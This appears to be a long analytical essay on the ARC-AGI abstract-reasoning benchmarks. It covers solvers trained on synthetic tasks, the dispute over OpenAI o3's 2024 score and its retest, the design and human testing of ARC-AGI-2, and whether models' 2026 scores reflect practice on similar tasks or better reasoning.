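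Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program that searches for short rules that explain the demonstrations. Hand-written pattern detectors based on Core Knowledge guide the search, and the program contains no neural network. It solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2 (13.33%), using about 30 seconds of CPU time per task.

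| Solver | Synthetic tasks in training | Starts from a language model | ARC-AGI-1, public | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BARC | up to 400,000 | yes | 56.75% | not reported |
| NVARC | about 94,000 | yes | not reported | 24% (private) |
| Tiny Recursive Model | none | no | about 45% | 8% (public) |
| Vakde's transformer | none | no | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | none | no | not reported | 13% (public) |

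On ARC-AGI-1, a small network with no synthetic tasks came within about 13 points of BARC. On ARC-AGI-2, NVARC scored about three times as high as the small networks. But BARC and NVARC also started from language models trained on enormous amounts of text and code, so the table can't separate that advantage from the effect of the synthetic tasks.

Li, Hu and colleagues report that a team led by Ekin Akyürek, which worked on test-time training, solved 47.1% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks with its own models and 61.9% after adding BARC's models. The gain of nearly 15 points is an estimate of what BARC contributed to an already strong solver, though it includes the benefit of having a second method that writes programs.

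Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, from which they conclude that the combination beats either part alone. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because NVARC's released model averaged 29.0% in Nguyen and Trinh's runs, and the 2.5-point difference is only slightly larger than the usual variation between runs.

### The 2026 competition

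Scores rose sharply in 2026. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had set a target of 85% on the private set and promised the grand prize to the top score, because it was the benchmark's last year. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85%. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) likewise reports that Chen's score came from hidden tasks in an offline run.

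A score of 91.25% on 120 tasks equals 109.5 tasks, with the half coming from partial credit. The standard error at that score is about 2.6 points, so the result is comfortably above the target and far above NVARC's 24.03%.

Faisal's general explanation for the year's progress, symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, doesn't show how much Chen or Tufa Labs relied on synthetic tasks. Two other teams' papers show more clearly what changed.

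*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) presents a system that scored 87.22% on the leaderboard shown during the competition, which is separate from the private results. The system uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with more than 100 billion parameters. Several copies of the model work independently on each task as coding agents, writing, running and correcting programs for the task's rule. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers. A related system, in which the agents keep files of confirmed and rejected rules, scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard.

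The model was too big for the competition hardware, so much of the work went into shrinking it. Frieder removed some of its specialised parts and stored others with three bits per number, then trained the result to behave like the original. On each track of the competition, one of the two selected submissions also used weights trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The paper's abstract doesn't mention synthetic tasks, and it concludes that no single component explains the score.

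Nguyen and Trinh used the same open model and hardware as Frieder but scored 56.67% on the semi-private tasks, compared with Frieder's 87%. The 30-point difference must come from how Frieder trained, compressed and deployed the model.

Nguyen and Trinh's work with a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, suggests that the base model and its reasoning time now matter more than practice on synthetic tasks. ARC Prize had measured the model at 42.4% on the semi-private set without a time limit, but it first scored 26.8% under the competition's limits. Nguyen and Trinh raised that to 44.0%, partly by training the model on 1,036 of its own correct solutions to public tasks, but mostly by managing its time better. Attempts that hit the limit on reasoning length were right only 8% of the time, so it helped to give every test input one long attempt before starting any second attempts.

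They also tried to teach the same model to answer without reasoning. About 97% of the 37,201 training examples were synthetic, and the model scored 2.1%, barely above the 1.5% that ARC Prize measured for the untrained model with reasoning switched off. This result is weak evidence about synthetic tasks in particular. A later version trained on real tasks failed even on tasks from its own training data, so the method itself may have been at fault.

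NVIDIA used synthetic tasks in 2025 because long reasoning didn't fit within the time limit. By late 2026, long reasoning did fit. Nguyen and Trinh calculate that the smaller Qwen model can produce about 62,000 tokens per test input within the twelve-hour limit.

### Practice or general skill

Chollet wanted a test that nobody could practise for in advance, and training on 400,000 ARC-like tasks looks like the practice he meant to prevent. Li, Hu and colleagues reply that BARC's real training data is the 160 seeds, and that the 400,000 tasks are only a way of working through what the seeds contain, much as a person might rehearse in dreams. On this view, BARC learns from few examples but uses a lot of computing power.

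Their own results count against part of this defence. With the same number of synthetic tasks, better descriptions from GPT-4 raised the score from 19.5% to 26.5%. Some of the useful knowledge therefore came from the language model that did the remixing, which was trained on far more than 160 examples. The seeds also contain rules that people had worked out and explained, and the system gets no credit for those under Chollet's developer-aware standard.

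The argument for general skill relies on the hidden tasks, which people wrote by hand, so neither BARC nor NVARC could have copied the answers from a generator. A solver that had only memorized the rules in its training tasks would fail on any hidden task that used a different rule. Test-time training also improved both solvers a lot, so they were learning from each new task's few demonstrations and not just recalling a rule.

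A hidden task can be new and still consist of familiar parts. BARC's accuracy levelled off as the number of seeds grew, and Vakde writes that the training set already contains every concept needed in the evaluation set. If both hold, a solver could solve many ARC-AGI-1 tasks by recombining a limited set of ideas. This skill is broader than knowing 400 rules but much narrower than being able to solve any task a person might invent.

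BARC's mistakes support the same conclusion. Li, Hu and colleagues sorted the public evaluation tasks into five groups by how well people did on them. Their models beat people on the hardest group but did worse than people on the easiest. The researchers suggest that some rules are simple as Python code but hard for people to see, while people find other tasks effortless because of prior knowledge that the generator doesn't capture. This pattern would be unlikely in a solver with human-like general skill, but might well appear in one that had practised on short Python programs.

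For the solvers of 2024 and 2025, practice seems the better description, as long as it includes practice at combining concepts and adapting to new examples. The best 2026 systems are harder to judge, because an agent that writes and tests a program for each task does much of its work after seeing the task. Its base model may also have been trained on ARC-like tasks, as critics suspect of several commercial models. Results on the competition's hidden tasks can't settle whether it was, because those tasks would be new even to a model that had practised on millions of similar ones.

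## The dispute over o3's score of December 2024

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model (a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers). ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview version scored 75.7% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5%. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 tasks, and gave no further details. Critics then asked whether a system trained on ARC tasks could still demonstrate the ability the benchmark was meant to detect.

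| Task set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million |
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion |

ARC Prize estimates, from the price of a later OpenAI model, that o3 cost $26 per semi-private task with six samples (independent attempts at the task) and $4,560 with 1,024. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. The cheaper run took first place on the public leaderboard, which had a spending limit of $10,000. Neither run could win the competition's grand prize, because entries had to run offline and o3 runs on OpenAI's servers. The score of 87.5% has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so it is also too imprecise to show that the model's true accuracy is above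 the prize threshold of 85%.

The hidden scores are 7 and 4 points below the public ones, within the 10 points that ARC Prize accepts as consistent. These small gaps are evidence against the idea that the preview had simply memorized the public evaluation answers. They don't show how the 300 training tasks affected the scores, because those tasks belong to neither set.

In the announcement, Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He wrote that he didn't consider o3 artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it still failed some very easy tasks.

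### Whether OpenAI was allowed to train on ARC tasks

Developers may train freely on the public training tasks, and Chollet answered critics by pointing out that this is what the set is for. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, agreed in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread* that the test was run legitimately under its rules.

Marcus complained that the announcement could easily lead livestream viewers to think that o3 had taken the test without preparation, with only a few sample items, as a person would. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had added to the confusion by saying that the company hadn't targeted the test. Marcus also passed on a complaint that the published graphs left out other strong results, including one from Jacob Andreas's laboratory at MIT that fell about halfway between o3 and its predecessor o1. The omission made o3's lead over the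 field look bigger than it was.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *ARC AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, made a narrower objection. It argued that even if the rules allowed o3 to train for ARC, it was unfair to compare its score with those of other general-purpose models without a caveat, because they hadn't trained for it. A reply said that much of the progress in machine learning comes from using a different setup with different data, so most of it would need the same caveat.

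The objection holds for the comparison with GPT-4o. If one model has been trained on ARC tasks and another hasn't, the difference between their scores mixes the effects of that training and of better reasoning. ARC Prize did label the o3 results "tuned" on its graph, though the label is vague.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *o3 oh my* (2024), observed that the best previous competition entries had trained on far larger sets of synthetic tasks, and thought it was to o3's credit that it had used only about 300 real ones. But those entries also had to run on the competition's limited hardware, and o3 had an enormous amount of other training.

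### How new the hidden tasks still were

Practice on the training set doesn't reveal the hidden tasks. By the standard of developer-aware generalization, each one was still new to o3 as long as neither the model nor anyone at OpenAI had seen it. OpenAI's servers had already received the semi-private tasks when ARC Prize tested GPT-4o. The tasks would not have been new to o3 if OpenAI had kept them, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

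But training on 300 solved tasks can make the next one more familiar. The model learns the format, in which it reads grids as rows of digits and has to get every cell right, and the kinds of rule ARC authors like. If Vakde is right that the training set contains every concept needed in the evaluation set, a model that has learned those concepts mainly has to recognise and combine them.

In the same announcement, ARC Prize wrote that a large ensemble of low-compute competition programs could now score 81% on the private set. The announcement doesn't explain how the ensemble chose between its members' answers, so a real solver might score lower. Even so, by the end of 2024, programs built specifically for ARC could apparently solve most of the hidden tasks between them. A score of 75.7% from a model that was also trained on ARC tasks is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the model had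 an ability those programs lacked.

Melanie Mitchell thought the practice went against the point of the benchmark. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), she listed the assumptions that had made ARC attractive to her: a solver needs little or no training on the domain, only a few demonstrations per task, and little computation. She found that the winners of the 2024 competition had violated all three, and that o3 had violated at least the last. Her first assumption is stricter than the benchmark's rules, which provide a training set. Marcus similarly argued that people don't need hundreds of examples before they can solve ARC tasks. But people come to the test with years of visual experience, and the preview could only read text.

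Rythm Garg of OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, replied that the ARC tasks were "a tiny fraction" of the material o3 had trained on. Another employee, who posts as Roon, mocked the idea that training on a training set was a scandal. The tasks' share of the data doesn't show how much they influenced o3, though. ARC suits reinforcement learning well because a program can check each answer exactly, so a few hundred tasks could supply many thousands of practice attempts. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it used them this way.

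Practice may also have improved something other than reasoning. *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, by Mikel Bober-Irizar (anokas), argues that earlier language models failed mostly because they lost track of large grids. To test this, Bober-Irizar took tasks that o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, had solved on the first try, and enlarged them by duplicating every row and column. The rule stays the same and people hardly notice the difference, but o1-mini solved about 80% fewer of the enlarged tasks. Some drop was likely on any retest, because the sample included only tasks the model had just solved, but 80% is too much to explain that way.

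If Bober-Irizar is right, part of o3's jump came from handling long rows of digits more reliably. That is a useful skill, and 300 practice tasks might well help with it, but ARC wasn't designed to measure it.

### Other preparation for ARC

Because programs in the 2024 competition had trained on synthetic tasks, people wondered whether OpenAI had done the same. Chollet wrote that, as far as he could tell, it had not. Mitchell had the same impression but said she wasn't certain, and neither of them could inspect the training data.

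Garg went somewhat further, describing the tested model as fully general and writing that OpenAI had done no additional ARC-specific training on the final version. Asked whether the team had thought about ARC-like problems while designing o3, he said it hadn't. His statements rule out a copy of o3 that OpenAI adapted to ARC at the last minute, which is what "tuned" suggests to many readers, but they don't establish what role the 300 tasks played earlier in the model's training.

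Clever prompting doesn't seem to have contributed much to o3's score. Brandon McKinzie of OpenAI said he had written one prompt format that looked clean and used it. The prompt told the model to find the common rule that maps an input grid to an output grid.

The amount of ARC data used to train o3 is slightly unclear. In December, ARC Prize wrote that o3 had trained on 75% of the public *training* set. Four months later it wrote that the preview had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 *dataset*. Taken literally, the second wording would mean at least 600 tasks, including some from the public evaluation set, which would make the scores of 82.8% and 91.5% on that set much less meaningful. The second wording is probably a loose paraphrase of the first. The semi-private scores would remain valid either way, unless OpenAI had also kept hidden tasks.

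### Whether search replaced insight

Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud work at Lab42, a Swiss research institute that hosted the ARC competitions of 2022 and 2023. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, argue that o3's score reflects knowledge and computing power, and that the format of ARC makes this possible. Their argument has two premises:

- All of Core Knowledge can be expressed as a small, finite set of operations. Every task then comes down to choosing some of them and combining them.
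- The demonstrations include their outputs, so a solver can test any candidate rule before it submits an answer.

A solver can therefore try combinations until one fits, which Pfister and Jud call "massive trialling". This often isn't possible outside such puzzles. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver can't try out thousands of ways to take a corner. Pfister and Jud conclude that a system built on massive trialling can't be a basis for AGI.

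The second premise is correct, and it applies to every ARC solver, including people, who also check their guesses against the demonstrations. The first premise is more doubtful. Chollet deliberately left the space of tasks undefined, and Pfister and Jud themselves note that his list of Core Knowledge is incomplete, since some tasks use logical operations such as AND and OR that he never mentions. If a list of operations needs additions when new tasks appear, it isn't quite "given" in advance.

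Pfister and Jud base their account of what o3 does on a guess by Chollet. He suggested that the model searches through many possible chains of thought, perhaps with a second model to evaluate them, somewhat as game-playing programs search through possible moves. Chollet thinks a system adapts to something new by recombining known functions into a new program, whereas Pfister and Jud consider this an inefficient way of applying existing skills.

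The guess may be wrong. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *OpenAI's o3* (Interconnects, 2024) that there was no evidence of such a search beyond hearsay. He thought it more likely that o3 was a single language model trained with more reinforcement learning than o1, and that OpenAI ran it many times and took the most common answer.

ARC Prize's token counts fit Lambert's explanation. On the semi-private tasks, the cheaper run used 33.5 million tokens over 600 samples, or about 55,800 per sample, and the expensive run used 5.7 billion over 102,400 samples, or about 55,700 per sample. The expensive run therefore produced more samples of about the same average length. The counts don't rule out some kind of search within each sample.

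Taking the most common answer differs from trying rules until one fits. If o3 reaches the correct grid in 40% of its attempts and its mistakes are spread over many different grids, a vote will almost certainly pick the correct one. If it reaches the same wrong grid half the time, more attempts only make that grid more likely to win. Voting makes a model more reliable on tasks it can already solve fairly often, but it can't select a correct answer that the model reaches only rarely, by luck.

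o3 also achieved most of its score with few attempts. Six samples gave 75.7%, and another 1,018 added 11.8 points. If stating and checking one candidate rule takes at least 300 tokens, six samples have room for at most about 1,100 candidates, whereas Icecuber's 142 operations give about 2.9 million chains of up to three steps. Whatever o3 did with those tokens, it must have chosen its candidates far more selectively than a blind search does.

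Mitchell came to a similar view. She had first written that solving the tasks by "brute-force compute" defeated the purpose of ARC, but she withdrew the term because the model generates its attempts intelligently. She now preferred "heuristic search", meaning search directed by a good but imperfect guide. She still objected to the cost, and she wanted to know whether o3 had found abstractions it could use elsewhere. She suggested testing such systems on variants of the same tasks and on tasks that use the same concepts in other domains.

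Researchers have since run part of that test. *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities* describes a preliminary study in which researchers gave o3 the ConceptARC tasks and scored both its answers and the rules it stated. In the larger study by Beger and colleagues, o3's correct grids came with a wrong or unintended rule much more often than people's did, so a correct grid from o3 is weaker evidence of the intended abstraction than one from a person.

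Pfister and Jud would replace ARC with a test in randomly generated worlds, such as a simulated Mars or a universe with four dimensions, and let no system enter the same world twice. This raises the same problem as task generators do. Pfister and Jud concede that the worlds would still have something in common, because people have to imagine and program them, and that a system could exploit this with enough training. They hope that greater diversity and limits on training time would keep the advantage small.

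### The retest of April 2025

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports much lower scores for the released model. Customers can choose among three settings for how long the model reasons, and ARC Prize tried all of them.

| Version of o3 | Direct training on ARC tasks | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private |
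| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preview, 6 samples | yes | 75.7% | not reported |
| Preview, 1,024 samples | yes | 87.5% | not reported |
| Released, low | no | 41% | 1.9% |
| Released, medium | no | 53% | 2.9% |

The medium setting returned answers for only 93 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been about 60%.

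At the high setting, most requests timed out or returned nothing. The model answered 37 of the 100 tasks and got about 30 of those (82%) right, so its score on the full set could have been from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize also noticed that the model tended to be right on the tasks that came back sooner, so 82% is almost certainly too high for the whole set.

In *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, Marcus treated the retest as a failure to replicate. He quoted Mike Knoop's report that the high setting had used up a test budget of more than $50,000 and returned results for fewer than half the tasks. He also suggested that, if the measures were the same, the released model might be worse than the system from Andreas's laboratory, which had reached 61%. The measures seem to differ, since the 61% appears to be the result that Akyürek's team achieved with BARC's help on the public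 evaluation tasks, which many solvers have found easier than the hidden ones.

Replication would require the same model, and OpenAI confirmed that the released one was different. ARC Prize lists five differences:

- OpenAI used a different underlying model.
- The released version could process images as well as text.
- It had less computation available for each answer.
- It had no direct training on ARC tasks, although some indirect exposure was likely because the tasks are public.
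- OpenAI had adjusted it for chat and other products.

The retest therefore showed that customers couldn't buy the December result, and Marcus's complaint about that was fair. The released model at medium scored nearly 23 points lower than the preview with six samples. Any of the five differences could have contributed to that gap, and the retest doesn't show which did. Less computation alone might explain a good part of it, since the released model gained 12 points between the low and medium settings.

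OpenAI hadn't trained the released model directly on ARC tasks, yet it scored 53%, about ten times GPT-4o's 5%. Chollet and colleagues list the ARChitects' competition program, which was built specifically for ARC, at 56% on the same tasks. Unless indirect exposure was very effective, most of the rise over GPT-4o must have come from general improvements in the model.

The low scores on ARC-AGI-2 add little to this dispute. In December, Chollet guessed that o3 might score below 30% on the new benchmark, and one critic on social media took this guess as proof that only ARC training had improved o3's ARC-AGI-1 score. But nearly every solver failed on ARC-AGI-2 at first. The ARChitects' program fell from 56% on ARC-AGI-1 to 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2, and Icecuber fell from 17% to 1.6%. Chollet and colleagues generally treat ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5% as noise. Because the harder tasks lowered the scores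 of prepared and unprepared systems alike, the drop can't be used to tell how much o3's preparation had helped.

### The missing experiment

Marcus quotes the scientist Adan Becerra, who asked for results from the same model without the ARC training, and reports that Chollet publicly agreed. Mitchell raised the same question in a footnote. ARC Prize wrote in December 2024 that it hadn't yet tested a version without that training. It last revised the prices on that page a year later, and the statement is still there.

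In the cleanest version of the experiment, OpenAI would train o3 twice from the same starting point. One run would include the 300 tasks, and the other would replace them with unrelated problems. ARC Prize would then give both models the same hidden tasks, with the same prompt and number of samples. Repeating the whole training would be very expensive, but if OpenAI added the ARC tasks only at a late stage, it could avoid most of the cost by repeating just that stage.

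With only 100 tasks, the experiment would detect only large effects. If the two models disagreed on 20 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about √20, or 4.5 tasks, so a gap of less than nine points could easily be chance. If the untrained model scored 50%, practice would clearly account for much of the preview's result, whereas a score of 70% would leave critics little basis for objecting to the training data. Even a large gap would not show whether the model had learned ARC's ideas from practice or only how to read and write its grids. A third model, trained on the same grids with trivial rules, could help distinguish these possibilities.

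Nobody has published this experiment for o3. The closest substitute comes from Nguyen and Trinh, who compared the open reasoning model Qwen3.8-27B with and without additional ARC training. The extra training made little measurable difference for this model. The two versions' scores differed by 6 of the 172 public test inputs, a gap well within chance (p = 0.49), even though some of the test tasks had appeared in the training material, which should have helped the trained version.

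That result doesn't carry over to o3 directly. Nguyen and Trinh trained Qwen on its own correct solutions, which may teach a model less than OpenAI's unknown procedure did. In their other comparison, they trained NVARC's model further on real ARC tasks, but it had already trained on a great many ARC-like puzzles. Qwen may also have been trained on ARC material before they began, as ARC Prize had already suspected of Google's Gemini 3. Both comparisons estimate how much further practice helps a model that may already know the format, while o3's critics wanted to know how much a model gains from its first 300 tasks.

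## Whether ARC-AGI-2 kept its tasks novel

Chollet and colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, long before o3 came close to solving ARC-AGI-1, and released it in March 2025. They kept the puzzle format, so existing solvers could run on the new tasks unchanged. People still wrote the tasks by hand, solving them still required only Core Knowledge, and the Foundation kept 240 of them hidden. By November 2026, the best commercial model solved almost 96% of the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize believes that practice on very similar tasks helped. If so, a hidden, hand-written task can still closely resemble tasks a model has practiced on.

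### Tasks with several interacting rules

According to the 2026 survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, most ARC-AGI-1 tasks take only one or two reasoning steps. Tasks this short suit brute-force search, because the number of possible chains of operations multiplies with every step. With icecuber's 142 operations, there are about 20,000 times as many six-step chains as four-step chains.

Chollet and colleagues therefore wrote tasks in which several rules work together. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In another, the solver places objects one at a time, and each position depends on the previous one, so the solver can't skip ahead. Some tasks have a rule that changes with context. In one of these, shapes go to the left or right side of the grid depending on the colour of their outline. Other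 tasks contain a legend. In one, the legend is a set of coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes, and every other shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

In their online description of the benchmark, Chollet and colleagues also report removing from the evaluation sets every task that an entry in the 2020 contest had solved. This makes the low scores of old programs less informative. Icecuber, for instance, scored only 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2, but it won the 2020 contest, and the Foundation had removed the tasks it solved there.

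The hidden sets got priority for new tasks, which came from the Foundation's staff and partners. Tasks that were already public stayed public. Reviewers checked for redundant pairs so that no two tasks would share a rule. Tasks can still share ideas, such as legends or objects that fit into holes, and Chollet and colleagues write that many use symbols or step-by-step placement.

### Testing the tasks on people

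The Foundation tested candidate tasks in a conference room, with up to 34 people at a time. Participants received $115 to $150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each task they solved. Over 515 sessions, the 407 participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs and solved 62% of them. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes. (The Foundation's later paper on ARC-AGI-3 gives about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task and 30 for an ARC-AGI-1 task, so it presumably measured time differently.)

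Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between people's success on the tasks and their occupation, programming experience or any other trait recorded. That supports the researchers' view that the tasks don't reward specialist knowledge.

The statement that people can solve 100% of the tasks is true by construction, since an evaluation task was included only if at least two people had solved it. But a typical participant solved only about two thirds of the inputs. Between two and ten people tried each task, too few to measure the difficulty of any one task precisely. If three out of five people solve a task, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The average over a set of 120 tasks is much more reliable, and the Foundation matched this average between the public, semi-private and private sets.

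### From 3% to 96% in eighteen months

All scores in this table are for semi-private tasks. The first score comes from Chollet and colleagues and the second from ARC Prize. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the two February scores in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, and the rest come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | o3 (medium) | 3.0% |
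| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated version | 84.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

The latest score corresponds to 115 of 120 tasks. Its standard error is about 1.8 points, so the order of the leading models is mostly noise. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.8% in the same month. All the leading models do far better than a typical participant in the Foundation's tests.

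Not every new model does well. In October 2026, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9% and Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 23.5%.

Scores on the public evaluation tasks rose too, and news reports sometimes put them next to scores on hidden tasks. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) covers the startup Poetiq, whose software has a language model write a program for each task, run it and correct the errors. In November 2025, Poetiq reported beating the human average of 60% on the public set, and a month later it reported 75% with GPT-5.2. By early December, the highest score ARC Prize had verified for a Poetiq system on the semi-private set was 54%. That system used Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31% on its own.

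The Decoder suggests that models do worse on hidden tasks because they have memorized public ones. The Poetiq scores are weak evidence for that, since the company may have used different models for the two sets, and the 54% score has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

### How practice could cover the hidden tasks

ARC Prize first raised the possibility of a new kind of overfitting in December 2025, when the best single model still scored below 40% on ARC-AGI-2. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones, and a hidden test set exposes this. Reasoning models can adapt somewhat to tasks that differ from their training data, so they can do well on hidden tasks they never trained on if some of their training tasks were similar enough.

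The April 2026 paper *ARC-AGI-3* adds a mechanism by which a model could get enough practice:

1. A model that knows the public tasks writes many more in the same style.
2. It tries to solve them and writes out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the answers. This is easy for ARC tasks, because an answer is an exact grid that is either right or wrong.
4. The developers train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
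5. The improved model starts again from the first step.

The Foundation writes that this loop could produce millions of tasks, enough to cover the space of ARC-like tasks densely. A model trained on them would need little or no adaptation to a hidden task.

A rough calculation shows how a hidden task can be unique and still familiar. If each task combines four ideas from a pool of 200, there are about 64.7 million possible combinations. If a developer generated a million tasks at random, there would be only a 1.5% chance that any of them used the same combination as a given hidden task. But on average, about 12 of them would share at least three of the hidden task's four ideas. With only two ideas per task, there would be just 19,900 combinations, and a million tasks would include each one about 50 times.

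Nobody can count the ideas behind real tasks this neatly, and some are much more common than others. The calculation still suggests why combining more rules made ARC-AGI-2 harder to cover, and why this may not have kept its tasks novel for long.

Because the ARC-AGI-2 tasks were written by hand, there was no official generator to practise with. If the Foundation's account is right, a capable language model trained on the public tasks can take the place of one.

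The account depends on the generated tasks being similar to the hidden ones, which is hard to achieve. In Nguyen and Trinh's experiments, nearly 96,000 synthetic tasks failed to help NVARC's model. Their input grids had a median of 750 cells, compared with 361 in the public evaluation set, and the tasks always contained six colours. Their rules came from a deterministic search through a formal language. A language model that had seen thousands of ARC tasks and discussions might imitate human authors more closely.

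Nguyen and Trinh trained Qwen3.8-27B on its own correct solutions, a process similar to the second half of the loop. The training made little measurable difference, but it used only about a thousand solutions, all to existing public tasks. The Foundation has in mind a process perhaps a thousand times larger.

### What Gemini's colour names show

The Foundation's published evidence is a line from its test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons at greater length. While working on a task, the model wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid". The prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours, but the model's colours match the standard ARC display, where 3 is green and 6 is magenta, or pink.

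Gemini had almost certainly learned the colours of these two digits from material about ARC. A model that matched digits to ten colours at random would get both right about one time in 90. The colours also differ from the usual numbering of computer terminals, in which 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

That material didn't have to include any hidden or synthetic tasks. The public task files store only numbers, so the colour names must have come from somewhere else, such as solver code, papers or online discussions. By late 2025 there was plenty of this on the web, and a model trained on a large part of the web would probably have learned which number stands for which colour, whether or not Google had done anything special for ARC. The colour names are therefore not evidence for or against Google having also trained Gemini on a million generated puzzles.

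*ARC Prize 2025*, published in January 2026, attributes the overfitting to training on a lot of public data. It acknowledges that ARC Prize can't determine whether the overfitting was accidental or intentional, or measure how much it helped. Three months later, the Foundation gave a more specific account, describing the loop that generates millions of tasks, but published no new evidence for it. The account covers leading models in general, but still cites the same line from one model, Gemini.

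Mike Knoop, the Foundation's co-founder, had defended Google a few weeks before the December announcement. He argued that a team trying to game ARC-AGI-2 would have gamed ARC-AGI-1 as well, where Gemini 3 still made obvious mistakes (TBPN Digest, *Mike Knoop on Gemini 3's ARC-AGI results*, 2025). This is a reasonable argument against deliberate targeting, but it doesn't rule out accidental overfitting. It also no longer applied by February 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1.

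The winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25% offline on the private set, so scores above 90% can be explained without a leak of semi-private tasks, though a leak is possible in principle.

### Better reasoning as an explanation

The models may simply have become better at reasoning. They improved at many other tasks during the same period. ARC Prize points to gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score in a 2025 university programming contest. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation calls detecting these advances the crowning achievement of its first two benchmarks.

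Its two views are consistent. It says dense practice works only because reasoning models can handle the remaining differences between the practice tasks and a hidden task. The disagreement is about how much of a 95% score comes from better reasoning and how much from the hidden tasks being very similar to the practice tasks.

Models score higher with more thinking time, which seems at first to suggest that they solve the tasks by reasoning. ARC Prize measured Qwen3.8-27B at 42.4% on the semi-private set with long reasoning, 22.8% with short reasoning and 1.5% with none. The model still had to work on each task, whatever practice it had had. Poetiq's software likewise raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points by letting it revise its answers.

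But in the Foundation's account, developers train the model on written-out reasoning, so a well-practised model would also reason at length during the test. The amount of reasoning can vary enormously even on a task that is easy for a model. ARC Prize reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think used 138,000 on it. Gemini 3 Pro may have used so few because it recognised a familiar pattern, or only because the task was easy.

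The weak models' results in October 2026 rule out one version of the practice explanation, that having ARC material on the web is enough for a high score. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Beam 1.0 were presumably trained on web data with at least as much ARC material as Gemini's, and NVIDIA's own researchers had created NVARC. Yet Nemotron solved about two of the 120 tasks. The strong models must have had better reasoning, more deliberate practice or both.

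### Experiments that could tell practice from reasoning

Outsiders could test the two explanations by writing new tasks in the same format but with ideas that don't appear in the published ones. They would then test these on people and keep the ones they find as hard as the tasks in ARC-AGI-2, since otherwise a drop in a model's score might just mean that the new tasks were harder. A model that reasons well should score about the same on both sets, while a model that relies on dense practice should do worse on the new one.

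P-ARC, the 50 handmade tasks from the PotARCin team, comes closest to such a test. Beger and colleagues judge it harder than ARC-AGI-1 but easier than ARC-AGI-2, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 45% on it, compared with 77% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Taken at face value, this is the drop we would expect if Gemini had been trained on tasks in the Foundation's style.

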